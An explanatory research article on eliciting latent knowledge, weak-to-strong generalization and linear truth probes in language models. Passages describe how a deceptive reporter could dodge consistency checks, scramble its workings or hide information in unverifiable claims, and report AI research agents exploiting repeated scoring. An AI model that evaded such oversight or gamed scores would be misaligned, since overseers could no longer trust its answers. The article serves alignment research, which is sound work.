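A different penalty compares a reporter's answers across many inputs. A person might notice two nearly identical clips in which the reporter mentions tampering only when the tampering is obvious. Other signs could be subtler. Suppose that repeatedly accessing a certain memory location helps to corrupt the camera feed, and that people can see the access but don't know what it does. When the access occurs, the predictor gives a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the vault really stops the robber, so the diamond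 looks safe about half the time. A person would give either possibility only a 1% chance.

A human simulator takes the predictor's footage and explains it as a person would. It therefore reports tampering in about 25% of cases and a successful defence in about another 25%. It almost never reports both, though they would coincide about 6% of the time if they were independent. A truthful reporter reports tampering in 49% of cases and a successful defence in 1%, with no such pattern. Developers could penalize the unexplained negative correlation between the simulator's two reports.

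A reporter could avoid this penalty too. It could start from the human simulator's answers, look for correlations that a checker would find suspicious, and adjust its answers until they disappear. To know which way to adjust, it has to find out where people's expectations about the footage are wrong. Running the full predictor many times to do this would take a lot of computation, but a model of intermediate size may be enough. If the person's model has size N, the intermediate one 2N and the predictor 10^12 × N, a thousand runs of the intermediate model take a tiny fraction of the computation of one run of the predictor.

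Christiano and colleagues suspect that there is always some way for a dishonest reporter to look consistent, since otherwise consistency checks would be enough to establish the truth. But they call their argument "very far from watertight", and a result from complexity theory gives some reason to hope that such checks could work. A checker with little computing power can verify many more claims by questioning two powerful provers separately than by questioning one, because neither prover knows what the other was asked. Comparing answers across randomly chosen inputs may make it similarly hard for a dishonest reporter to stay consistent.

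### How the prize proposals fared

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals in the first two months of 2022. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. A proposal earned a prize if it seemed to overcome all the counterexamples that the Center had listed. The Center then published new counterexamples to the main families of proposals, so the prizes went to ideas that it could counter only by making further pessimistic assumptions.

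Some entrants received honourable mentions for trying to recognize a human simulator by what it contains. One method trains a second model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations. Another measures how much one has to alter the reporter before it predicts people well. Both would fail on an obfuscated human simulator, whose internal workings are scrambled so that nobody can reuse them for another purpose. Cryptographers study a strong form of such scrambling, but weaker forms would defeat these methods. The scrambled simulator is longer and slower than the plain one, but training would still favour it over the truthful reporter if translation takes much more computation than simulation. Ordinary training doesn't reward scrambling, so the same measurements might be informative if developers only looked at the results and never trained against them.

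The largest group of prizewinners rewarded a reporter for answers that help a second AI system, for example to guess the predictor's activations. But a reporter can encode that information in the wording of false answers. If developers restrict the wording, the reporter can instead encode the information in claims about things nobody can check. In the Center's example, the reporter can choose any story about what is happening on the dark side of the moon, and its choice can carry the information.

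An entry from Sam Marks required reporters to be continuous, so that a small change in the predictor's activations changes the answer only slightly. Suppose a robber puts up a fake screen in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, and so on, until the tenth screen goes up between two camera frames. A truthful reporter answers almost identically about the ninth and tenth attempts, while a human simulator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe". But the predictor may store its knowledge in something like sentences, where inserting "not" barely changes the activations but completely changes the facts they represent. In that case the truthful reporter is discontinuous too.

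Other entrants limited how much of the predictor the reporter can read. If the reporter selects which activations it reads, the early-tampering robber is again a counterexample, because a few activations may determine what a person will believe before they determine what is true. If developers choose a fixed set of activations, the predictor may not store a given fact in the same place every time.

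The proposal closest to ordinary practice trains a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors. For a simple enough predictor, honest translation may be the easiest rule to learn, and each later reporter would need only a small update. The Alignment Research Center notes that many machine-learning researchers hold a similar hope, that a system trained to be honest early will stay honest. The difficulty comes when a predictor acquires a new way of representing the world, as when one that models the Game of Life by tracking gliders begins to track cells. The new representation may at first contribute very little to the predictions, but translating it requires a whole new set of rules at once. Adding a human simulator for that part alone is simpler, and the resulting reporter translates some of the predictor's knowledge and predicts what people would believe about the rest. Developers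 of language models usually train question answering after most of the predictive learning is over, so they may not have an early honest reporter to preserve.

Christiano and colleagues suggested that, if no complete solution arrived in time, developers of a powerful system could train many reporters with different penalties and data, and reject an action if any reporter mentioned tampering. A reporter that raises an alarm where a person wouldn't is unlikely to be imitating a person. The method stops working once developers reward reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with each other.

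### What ordinary training already supplies

A standard network passes every input through the same layers, so a reporter that finds the answer in layer 10 of 40 takes as long as one that finds it in layer 40. The loss is not affected by which layer finds it. *Deception I ain't got time for that*, a post on using speed to discourage deceptive models, accordingly treats a speed bias as something developers add by modifying the training process. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* discusses ways to add one, including directly estimating the model's circuit depth.

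The fixed pass does limit the reporter, though, because everything it computes has to fit into its layers. A linear probe, the extreme case, can't run a person's inference at all, so it can act as a human simulator only if the predictor has already computed what a person would conclude. This limit favours truthful reporting where the predictor has no model of people to reuse, but it helps much less in a language model, which has one. The limit is also looser for models that write out intermediate reasoning, because they can make many passes before they answer.

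Training may also reward saving capacity indirectly. If one network both predicts and reports, the capacity it uses to simulate a rater is unavailable for anything else. *Scheming AIs* (2023), which examines whether models might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later, suggests that savings in parameters and computation matter more early in training, when models are weaker. The same reasoning would apply to reporters, but the savings may be small in a large network.

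Penalties on weights might also penalize computation. Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, studies residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to a running total. He proves that minimizing a certain measure of the weights' size comes close to finding the smallest circuit of logical operations that fits the data. A circuit has to contain every operation it performs, so this bias would penalize a simulator's long inference, unlike a bias towards short descriptions.

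The guarantee is loose, however, because the size of the circuit found may be as large as the square of the smallest circuit's size. If a truthful reporter took 10,000 operations, the bound would be 100 million, and a human simulator that took 100,000 would fall well within it. The measure also weights each parameter by its effect on the output, unlike ordinary weight decay, and Jacot leaves proving that gradient descent reaches the minimum to future work. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) instead relates weight size to the length of the shortest program, which doesn't depend on how long the program runs. Theory therefore doesn't yet establish how far ordinary weight penalties favour fast reporters.

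Ordinary training mostly lacks the remaining pressures. An answering component normally reads the last layer, where downstream results are as easy to reach as upstream ones. The usual loss scores each answer separately, without comparing a reporter's answers across clips, and it includes no search for other predictors that the reporter would work with. The exception is continuity, which ordinary training partly provides, because a linear probe with small weights can't change its output much when the activations change only slightly. Developers would have to add the rest, and every version that Christiano and colleagues or the prize entrants worked out in detail met a counterexample.

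## What happens when the training labels contain mistakes?

The arguments from length and speed depend on the assumption that both reporters match the training labels equally well. If some labels are wrong, the human simulator can match them better. Suppose the SmartVault's raters mistake a certain glare on the lens for tampering, and always label such clips "tampered" although the camera works. Training penalises the truthful reporter for answering "not tampered" on each of these clips, but does not penalise the human simulator, which predicts the raters' mistake. Training then favours the truthful reporter only if the inductive bias towards it outweighs these penalties.

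### What each mistake costs

An idealized learner shows how the bias and the penalties trade off. It chooses the reporter that gives the shortest complete description of the labels, which consists of the reporter itself and a list of corrections for the labels it gets wrong:

total length = L(reporter) + L(corrections)

If a fraction *p* of *n* yes-or-no labels differ from the reporter's answers, the corrections take about *n* × H(*p*) bits, where

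H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Suppose there are 100,000 labels and the truthful reporter is 20,000 bits shorter than the human simulator. Both figures are invented. Suppose also that the human simulator reproduces every mistake, so it needs no corrections. The outcome then depends on the error rate:

| Labels that are wrong | Corrections the truthful reporter needs | Shorter in total |
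|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 bits | Truthful reporter, by 20,000 bits |
| 1% | About 8,100 bits | Truthful reporter, by about 11,900 bits |
| 3.1% | About 20,000 bits | Neither |
| 5% | About 28,600 bits | Human simulator, by about 8,600 bits |

The truthful reporter's initial advantage stays the same as labels accumulate, but the corrections it needs for mistaken labels keep growing. At an error rate of 1%, training starts to favour the human simulator after about 250,000 labels. With a million labels, training favours the human simulator once the error rate passes roughly 0.2%. Collecting more labels of the same quality therefore makes the problem worse.

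Random mistakes, by contrast, don't reduce the truthful reporter's advantage. If raters occasionally press the wrong key, nothing in the clip indicates which labels are wrong, so both reporters have to store the corrections one by one. At a 5% error rate, each needs 28,600 bits of corrections. If a fifth of those mistakes are predictable from the clip, the human simulator saves only about 4,400 bits, which is less than the truthful reporter's advantage. The overall error rate therefore matters less than the number of mistakes a reporter could predict from the question.

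Real networks don't store corrections as explicit lists, and developers often stop training well before a network has memorized every odd label. The truthful reporter also may not be shorter than the human simulator to begin with, and if it is longer, each systematic mistake in the labels widens the gap.

### Better labels or more tolerance

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that, in a sense, their approach requires zero systematic error. They still treated mistaken labels as a secondary problem in their report, because they saw many promising ways to remove or tolerate mistakes and thought the inductive bias might be a more fundamental obstacle. Developers probably have to change the training method anyway, and they may not know what kind of labels the new method needs until they have it. A method whose inductive bias favours the truthful reporter also leaves some margin for error. The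 margin is 3.1% in the example above, but nobody knows what it would be for a method that doesn't exist yet.

One proposed remedy is to train on approval instead of imitation. Imitation penalises any departure from a person's exact answer, so the truthful reporter is penalised for not matching the person's arbitrary choices, which the human simulator can copy. Training on approval compares an answer with an alternative and penalises it only if it is unambiguously worse. This should avoid the problem, because with nearly perfect data an honest answer should never be unambiguously worse.

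The comparison works poorly for probabilities. If the diamond stays on its pedestal, it isn't clear that an answer of 10% was worse than an answer of 90%. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose having the reporter answer questions about one definite course of events, sampled from the predictor's distribution. Repeated sampling recovers the probabilities.

Under approval, a mistake hurts the truthful reporter only if the rater is confident and wrong. Developers could train an AI critic to point out how a judgment might be wrong, for example by mentioning that glare can look like tampering. The rater might then withhold judgment on many clips, which does no harm as long as enough confident labels remain. Christiano and colleagues expect such criticism to be fairly easy for a system that can predict events and people's judgments of them, since it must have a clear model of how people draw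 conclusions. The critic helps only if raters can recognize a good caveat.

A reporter that needs fewer training examples can tolerate a higher error rate in its labels. If 10,000 labels are enough, any error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is safe, because the data will probably contain no mistakes. But some ways of learning from less data, such as letting the reporter reuse the predictor's parameters, favour the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues also suspect that a truthful reporter may need a lot of data in the hardest cases, where the reporter is complex compared with the predictor.

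If training takes a billion labels, the error rate has to be about one in a billion. People may be able to achieve this with enough care and paranoia, but applying that care to every label might cost too much. Developers could instead look for the few labels that make the reporter answer like the human simulator. To find them, they would take situations in which the two reporters disagree and use influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. They could then discard those labels or check them again.

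Finding and rechecking mislabelled examples works best when mistakes are rare. If a thousand clips show the same glare with the same wrong label, no single clip stands out, and a rater who rechecks one may repeat the mistake. Christiano and colleagues assume a small number of influential mistakes, and they think developers would be in a very good position if the inductive bias favoured the truthful reporter and only a tiny fraction of the data favoured the alternative.

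### Small models as fallible raters

Researchers can test whether trained networks copy a labeler's mistakes by using a weak model as the labeler. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran the first large test of this kind at OpenAI. They fine-tuned a small language model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. The small model is the supervisor and the large one the student. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels, which gives the ceiling. They measured success as the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

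share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

One of the smaller experiments in "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as the supervisor. AlexNet labelled 56.6% of the test images correctly. The student, a linear probe on a stronger vision model, scored 74.9% when trained on correct labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels. The student trained on AlexNet's labels therefore closed about 42% of the gap between AlexNet and the student trained on correct labels (7.6 of 18.3 percentage points).

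The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. On 22 language benchmarks, which Burns and colleagues converted to yes-or-no questions, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when they were close in size to their supervisors, but almost nothing when the supervisor was one of the smallest models. The share recovered on chess puzzles also fell as the student grew.

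The third task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Developers train reward models to do this and then train chatbots to score well on them. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on this task and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human judgments will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without additional work.

Almost every student did better than its supervisor, so the students weren't simply imitating. But a student can do well without reporting what it knows. In the reward-modelling task, the correct labels are people's preferences, so a student that closes the whole gap has become better at predicting what people prefer. Burns and colleagues think the models may have seen many questions similar to those in the language tasks in their pretraining text, a problem they call pretraining leakage. A student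 might therefore close the gap in those tasks, too, by predicting what a competent person would say. The AlexNet experiment avoids this problem because the stronger vision model saw no labels during pretraining, but its task is recognizing objects in pictures, where people are rarely mistaken.

### Which mistakes the students copied

With unlimited data, a student that fits its supervisor's labels should imitate the supervisor perfectly and recover none of the performance gap. Training runs showed signs of this. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the reward-modelling task often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap on that task and 15 more on the language tasks. Developers couldn't do this in practice, because finding the best moment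 requires correct labels.

Burns and colleagues also measured how often the student agreed with its supervisor. If a supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, a perfect student agrees with it on 70%. In many cases, the actual students agreed with their supervisors noticeably more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some mistakes.

Larger student models copied fewer of the mistakes in their supervisors' labels. This is surprising because a larger model has more capacity to fit those labels, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues suggest that a small model's mistakes may be hard for pretrained models to reproduce, at least from limited data. Pretraining may well do little to teach a larger model the mistakes small models make, but it strongly favours learning the mistakes people make, because people wrote the training text. Burns and colleagues therefore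 warn that their setup may make generalization look better than it will be with human supervisors.

One experiment tested an extreme case by adding a sentence to every question that stated the supervisor's label and asked for the student's opinion. The student could match the labels by repeating them from the prompt, and the average share of the performance gap recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. Predicting a person's judgment is harder than reading it in the prompt, so this result is a lower bound on recovery for students that can predict their raters well.

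In a more controlled experiment, Burns and colleagues used linear probes on the activations of one model answering science questions. The supervisor could read only some of the numbers in the activations, while the student could read all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly. A student trained on the supervisor's labels scored hardly better than the supervisor. They then replaced those labels with correct labels, flipping some at random until the accuracy matched the supervisor's. A student trained on these was substantially more accurate than its labels.

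A third version added random flips to labels from a supervisor that the student could reproduce. The student's performance came close to that of the original supervisor. It filtered out the random mistakes and kept the predictable ones, as the idealized learner would.

They also created several sets of labels with the same error rate but different kinds of mistakes. One set flipped random labels, another flipped the labels on the longest questions, and another flipped the labels on questions that a well-trained student answered correctly with the most confidence. How well the student generalized varied widely with the kind of mistake. Students learned mistakes on long questions much faster than they learned a weak model's own mistakes. With random flips, accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

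Burns and colleagues tried penalising complexity more strongly, using heavier weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and fine-tuning restricted to simple changes in the weights, but found no significant improvement. These attempts were preliminary, and the students were already poor imitators, so the penalties had little to correct. Still, the results give no evidence that a general preference for simple solutions helps a student overcome bad labels.

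An extra training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when the labels disagree, helped much more. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. The term strengthens whatever answer the pretrained model already leans towards, so it favours truthful reporting only if that answer reflects what the model has worked out rather than what people usually say.

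A student may also hold more correct information than it reports. On a subset of the language tasks, fine-tuning the large model on correct labels gave 82% accuracy, and training a linear probe on correct labels without fine-tuning gave 72%. Burns and colleagues then fine-tuned the large model on the supervisor's flawed labels and trained a linear probe on the result with correct labels. This probe reached 78%, well above the accuracy of the fine-tuned student. Training on flawed labels had apparently made the right answers easier to extract from the activations, even though the student didn't always give them.

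### How the result has held up

Researchers have since repeated the experiment with open models, and the share of the gap that students recover varies widely. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) used a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to supervise one with 70 billion. The student initially recovered 7% of the gap on grade-school maths problems and 36% on harder competition problems. For a pair of DeepSeek models, the figures were 51% and 66%.

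A training method designed to reduce overfitting to the weak labels raised all four figures to between 90% and 127%. A share above 100% means the student did better than the same model trained on correct labels, so the "ceiling" can be exceeded. A student can recover a large share of the gap and still have low accuracy. The Llama student that recovered 121% of the gap on the competition problems solved only 35% of them.

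*EnsemW2S* (2025) combines weak models to get better supervision, and its baseline is a replication of Burns and colleagues' method on science questions. It reported gains when supervisor and student worked on questions of similar difficulty. When the supervisor learned from easy questions and the student faced hard ones, very small supervisors did not improve much larger students, even though the supervisors had become more accurate.

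*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists several current explanations for why students outperform their supervisors: the student's greater capacity, heavier regularization than the supervisor had, and stopping before the student has absorbed all of the supervisor's mistakes. The last two are choices developers make in training, so a student's accuracy depends on more than what it knows. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise concludes from theory and experiments that developers should avoid training the student too long on weak labels.

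Stopping training early limits the damage from systematic mistakes in the labels but doesn't correct them. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyses students that first learn from one biased source and then train briefly on a weak supervisor's labels, which have their own bias. It proves that, within its framework, such students don't converge on the right answers however much data they get. Mixing two biased sources generally can't remove the bias. Similarly, giving the idealized learner more labels with the same systematic mistakes only strengthens the case for the wrong reporter.

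### Learning where the labeler goes wrong

If a labeler's mistakes depend on the question, a training method could try to learn the pattern and correct for it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe such a method in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They used a model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion in predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning methods from earlier work and recovered at most 23% of the gap between the small model's performance and that of the larger model trained on correct labels. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for a combined 800 hours, and their best method recovered 97%.

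One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78%, estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong. It uses features such as the supervisor's confidence, the large model's own preference and whether that preference changes when the question has different wording. It then combines the label with the large model's preference by Bayes' rule. Suppose the label is "A is better", but the large model gives A only a 20% chance. If labels of this sort are wrong 5% of the time, the probability of A comes to

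(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 83%,

so the label mostly stands. If they are wrong 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 27%, and the student trains on a label that favours B. (These numbers are illustrative.) The method then repeats the estimate twice, using the student's predictions in place of the original model's.

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and each time they received a score computed from the correct labels. Developers wouldn't have this advantage with questions whose answers they can't check. Wen and colleagues found that the agents exploited it. On a maths task, for instance, one agent discovered that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, and picking that answer requires neither the supervisor's labels nor the large model's knowledge. Wen and colleagues also applied the method that estimates labelling errors to a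 preference task, using Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they failed to draw out the large model's preferences properly, since those preferences were too weak to correct many labels.

Methods that choose which labels to trust can miss systematic mistakes. Another of the agents' methods, which recovered 75%, keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the large model's internal representations. Fit is judged partly by whether a simple classifier can predict the labels from those representations. This filter should remove random mistakes, but a systematic mistake can be as predictable as a correct answer. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies supervisors with systematic biases and proposes retraining the student on the examples about which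 it is most confident. This helps if the student's confidence is less biased than the supervisor's labels.

Confident mistakes seem to be the most harmful. *Trust Functions* (2026), which proposes a way to learn when to rely on a weak supervisor's label, notes that students trained on weak labels generally perform worse than those trained on correct ones. It also cites earlier evidence that confidently wrong labels can make a student fail completely when the questions it faces differ from those it trained on. Approval-based training discards labels the rater is unsure about, so it keeps the confident mistakes unless a critic makes the rater doubt them.

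All of these corrections rely on the student knowing something that its supervisor doesn't. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters by measuring how similar two models' answers are beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity. Across 12 supervisor-student pairs, the student gained more on tasks where its answers differed more from the supervisor's.

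They also found that language models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models become more capable. If a model's mistakes also become more like those of its human raters, it will have less reason to reject their wrong labels. A rater who believes a popular misconception labels it "true", and a model that has read the misconception many times may already tend to give the same answer.

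## Why do language models come to represent truth as a direction?

A reporter has little left to learn if the predictor's activations already separate true statements from false ones. The activations at one layer are a list of numbers, so each statement a model reads corresponds to a point in a space with one dimension per number. If the points for true statements lie on one side of a flat boundary and the points for false ones on the other, a truth direction runs across the boundary, and a reporter only has to measure how far along it a point lies. Researchers have found such directions in many language models. How much they help the truthful reporter depends on why they arise and on what else the activations encode just as simply.

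### How a probe reads a direction

On a layer 4,096 numbers wide, a linear probe computes

p = σ(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₄₀₉₆*x*₄₀₉₆ + *b*).

The *x*'s are the activations, the *w*'s are weights, *b* is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so *p* can serve as the probability that the statement is true. The probe has 4,097 parameters, about one for every two million parameters in an 8-billion-parameter model.

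To fit the probe, researchers run the model on labelled statements, record its activations and adjust the probe's weights, leaving the model unchanged, until p is close to 1 on the true statements and close to 0 on the false ones. The fitting problem is convex, so when no small change to the weights reduces the error, they have found the best probe. A cruder method skips the fitting and takes the direction to be the average activations for true statements minus the average for false ones.

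Success on the training statements proves little, because a probe with 4,097 parameters can generally separate any 4,097 points, whatever their labels. The probe has to work on new statements, preferably about other subjects. If it does, the model must already have done most of the computation needed to tell true statements from false ones, since the probe only takes a weighted sum, which can't look up a country's capital or check a translation.

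Ordinary training should also find such a readout easily. In its final step, a language model scores each word in its vocabulary as a possible next word by taking a weighted sum of the last layer's activations. If those activations contain a truth direction, adjusting the weights for "yes" and "no" is enough to make the model's answers follow it.

### Finding the direction without labels

Human labels contain human mistakes, so Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a clear statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false. Few features of a text other than truth follow this pattern.

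The method starts with yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and writes each one out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The model reads both versions. Their activations differ partly because the last word differs, so the method subtracts the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and likewise for "No". It then fits a probe that gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", by minimizing the average of

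[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always answered 0.5 would make this term zero, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises the probe unless one of the probabilities is low. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the total loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The total is 0.25 if both are 0.5 and 1.45 if both are 0.9. To answer the question, the method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives "yes" a probability of 0.85 in the first example.

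A probe with its two ends swapped satisfies the logic just as well, so the method doesn't determine which end means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both readings on the test questions and kept the better one. This uses a little information from the labels and guarantees a score of at least 50%.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* tested a method for answering questions using a model's unlabelled activations. It covered six models and ten sets of questions about sentiment, topics, common sense and reading comprehension. The averages exclude one model that had trained on most of these sets. Over the other five, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any leaning towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe fitted to correct labels gave 83.7%. The method therefore closed only about a quarter of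 the gap between asking the models and using labels, but before 2022 it wasn't obvious that unlabelled activations would give better-than-chance accuracy.

Burns and colleagues also looked for knowledge that a model has but doesn't state. They put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, hoping that the model would continue the pattern. This had little effect on most models. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the probe on its activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA therefore seemed to retain knowledge that its answers didn't show, but it may not have been imitating the errors. The models behaved much the same when the preceding questions had correct answers, so Burns and colleagues thought that the unusual prompt itself might have lowered the accuracy.

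The direction was also easy to find. The probe often worked with very few question pairs, and sometimes with one. Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method that uses no consistency loss. They took the difference between the two versions' activations for each pair, then found the direction along which these differences vary most. This method reached 70.1% accuracy. They concluded that truth is a salient feature, meaning that it accounts for much of the variation in the activations.

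The same result suggests that the logic in the loss matters less than the pairs. A later reviewer of Collin Burns's companion post, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, reached this view after reading the follow-up work. Two versions of a question that differ in little except their truth will differ mainly along a truth-like direction, and most methods that look for the main difference will find it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the method implicitly assumes that, once the "Yes"/"No" difference is removed, the most prominent remaining feature is the knowledge it is looking for. The reviewer judged that contrast-consistent search doesn't reliably find a single truth direction.

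### Tests on plain statements

Burns and colleagues used many kinds of questions, some long and complicated. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used short statements that the models almost certainly understood, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" or "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They tested Meta's three LLaMA-2 models, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

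Marks and Tegmark had to rule out that a probe detects probable text instead of true text, since the two often coincide. Truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that the largest model gave to their plain statements about cities. The correlation was negative for negated statements, at −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for translations of Spanish words. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. They also collected text that makes no factual claim and ended each piece with either a likely or an unlikely word. Probes fitted to tell these endings apart did worse than chance at identifying true statements in sets where those tend to be improbable, so the models represent something more than plausibility.

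To find where a model stores the truth of a statement, Marks and Tegmark gave it the false sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether it was true. They then ran the model on the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", saved the activations, and copied them one at a time into the first run. The answer moved towards "TRUE" when they copied activations at the city's name, at the end of the sentence or at the very end of the prompt. The activations over the last word and full stop seemed to represent whether the whole sentence was true, and they fitted their probes there.

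In the two larger models, a probe fitted only to comparisons of numbers was more than 95% accurate at telling true statements about Spanish translations from false ones. This transfer is hard to explain if the probe had learned something specific to numbers. The transfer depended on the model's size. In the smallest model, statements about numbers clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the middle one, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements each separated into true and false, but along opposite directions, so a probe fitted to one kind would label true statements of the other kind false, and false ones true. In the largest, both kinds separated along the same direction. Marks and Tegmark read this as larger models forming more general concepts.

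A probe can classify statements along a direction that the model itself never uses. Marks and Tegmark therefore added the probe's direction to the activations of false statements, subtracted it from those of true ones, and measured how far the model's answers moved. Their scale runs from 0, for no effect, to 1, where the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones (or the reverse). Suppose the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" averages −0.8 for false statements and +0.8 for true ones. If the intervention raises the first figure to 0.56, the effect is (0.56 + 0.8) / 1.6 = 0.85. The results on Spanish translations include these:

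| Where the direction comes from | 13 billion: false to true | 13 billion: true to false | 70 billion: false to true | 70 billion: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, statements about cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Fitted probe, same statements | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Difference of averages, likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

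The fitted probe and the difference of averages classified the translations about equally well, but in the 13-billion-parameter model the difference of averages moved the answers about twice as much. Marks and Tegmark attribute this to interference. If another feature's direction overlaps with the truth direction, a fitted probe tilts away from truth, which reduces the overlap. The tilt improves the probe's classification but moves it off the direction the model uses.

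The last row of the table casts doubt on the claim that the intervention acts on truth. A direction fitted to plausible text still changed many answers, even though plausibility is a poor guide to truth overall. Marks and Tegmark couldn't fully explain this, but suggest that truth and probability were strongly correlated (0.95) in the translations they tested. Some of the effect of the truth directions may come from plausibility too. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that tests using such uncontroversial statements can't distinguish truth from what people commonly believe.

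### How many features resemble truth?

Burns argued in his 2022 post that a model's activations should contain only a handful of features that behave like truth. If there were thousands, finding the right one would take a lot of information. He imagined a successor to GPT-3, trained on human text, that knows things no person knows. On a typical passage, it might help such a model to represent whether a claim is true and whether a person would think so. It would hardly ever help to represent whether Bill Gates would think so, unless the passage is about him. The model would therefore compute the first two features routinely and the third only when the text calls for it.

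Choosing one of eight candidates takes only 3 bits of information, and choosing one of 1,024 takes only 10. Burns expected between 1 and 3 bits to be enough. He proposed listing the candidates by running a search like his own repeatedly, each time looking for a consistent feature that doesn't correlate with those already found. To choose between "true" and "what a person would say", he suggested using questions that only the model can answer. The feature for human opinion should hover around 50% on these, because people don't know the answers, while the feature for the model's own view should be confident. A third candidate, what a misaligned AI system would say, would be harder to exclude, and he only sketched a way to do it.

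Burns's argument concerns a search that developers would run after training. Ordinary training on labels includes no such search, and its data lack the few bits of information needed to tell the feature for truth from the one for human opinion. Correct labels fit both features equally well, and systematically mistaken labels fit the one for human opinion better.

The argument also assumes that a very capable model would represent the truth of claims no person can judge. Burns reasoned that if a prompt gave correct answers to several questions that no person could judge, a good enough predictor would continue with correct answers, and to do that it would have to represent that the text so far is true. He thought there was about a 75% to 80% chance that either models will represent truth this way or developers can easily change the prompt or the training so that they do. Most of that probability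 came from the second possibility, so he thought ordinary training alone was less likely than not to be enough. He also guessed that models of the time represented only something like what a person would call true.

### Why predicting text rewards tracking truth

The core of Burns's reasoning is that true text tends to continue with more true text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, and work out how this pattern would affect a model in training. A writer who has just claimed that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely to go on to say that the Earth is flat, so a model that recognizes the first claim as false can better predict the second.

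To check whether falsehoods cluster in real text, they used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each mentioned event happened. The annotators were certain about roughly 71,000 mentions, and 2.09% of these were of events that did not happen. If these were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be of events that did not happen with probability 0.0209², or about 0.00044. The actual figure was 0.0009, roughly double. The share of such events also varied 23% more from article to article than it would by chance.

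The clustering is real, but it is weak support for the hypothesis because the annotators judged whether events happened, not whether claims were true. A truthful report that a company did not sign a contract and did not dismiss its director mentions two events that never happened. An accurate article full of such denials would add to the clustering. The news figures would therefore fit a model that learns to track denial just as well as one that learns to track truth.

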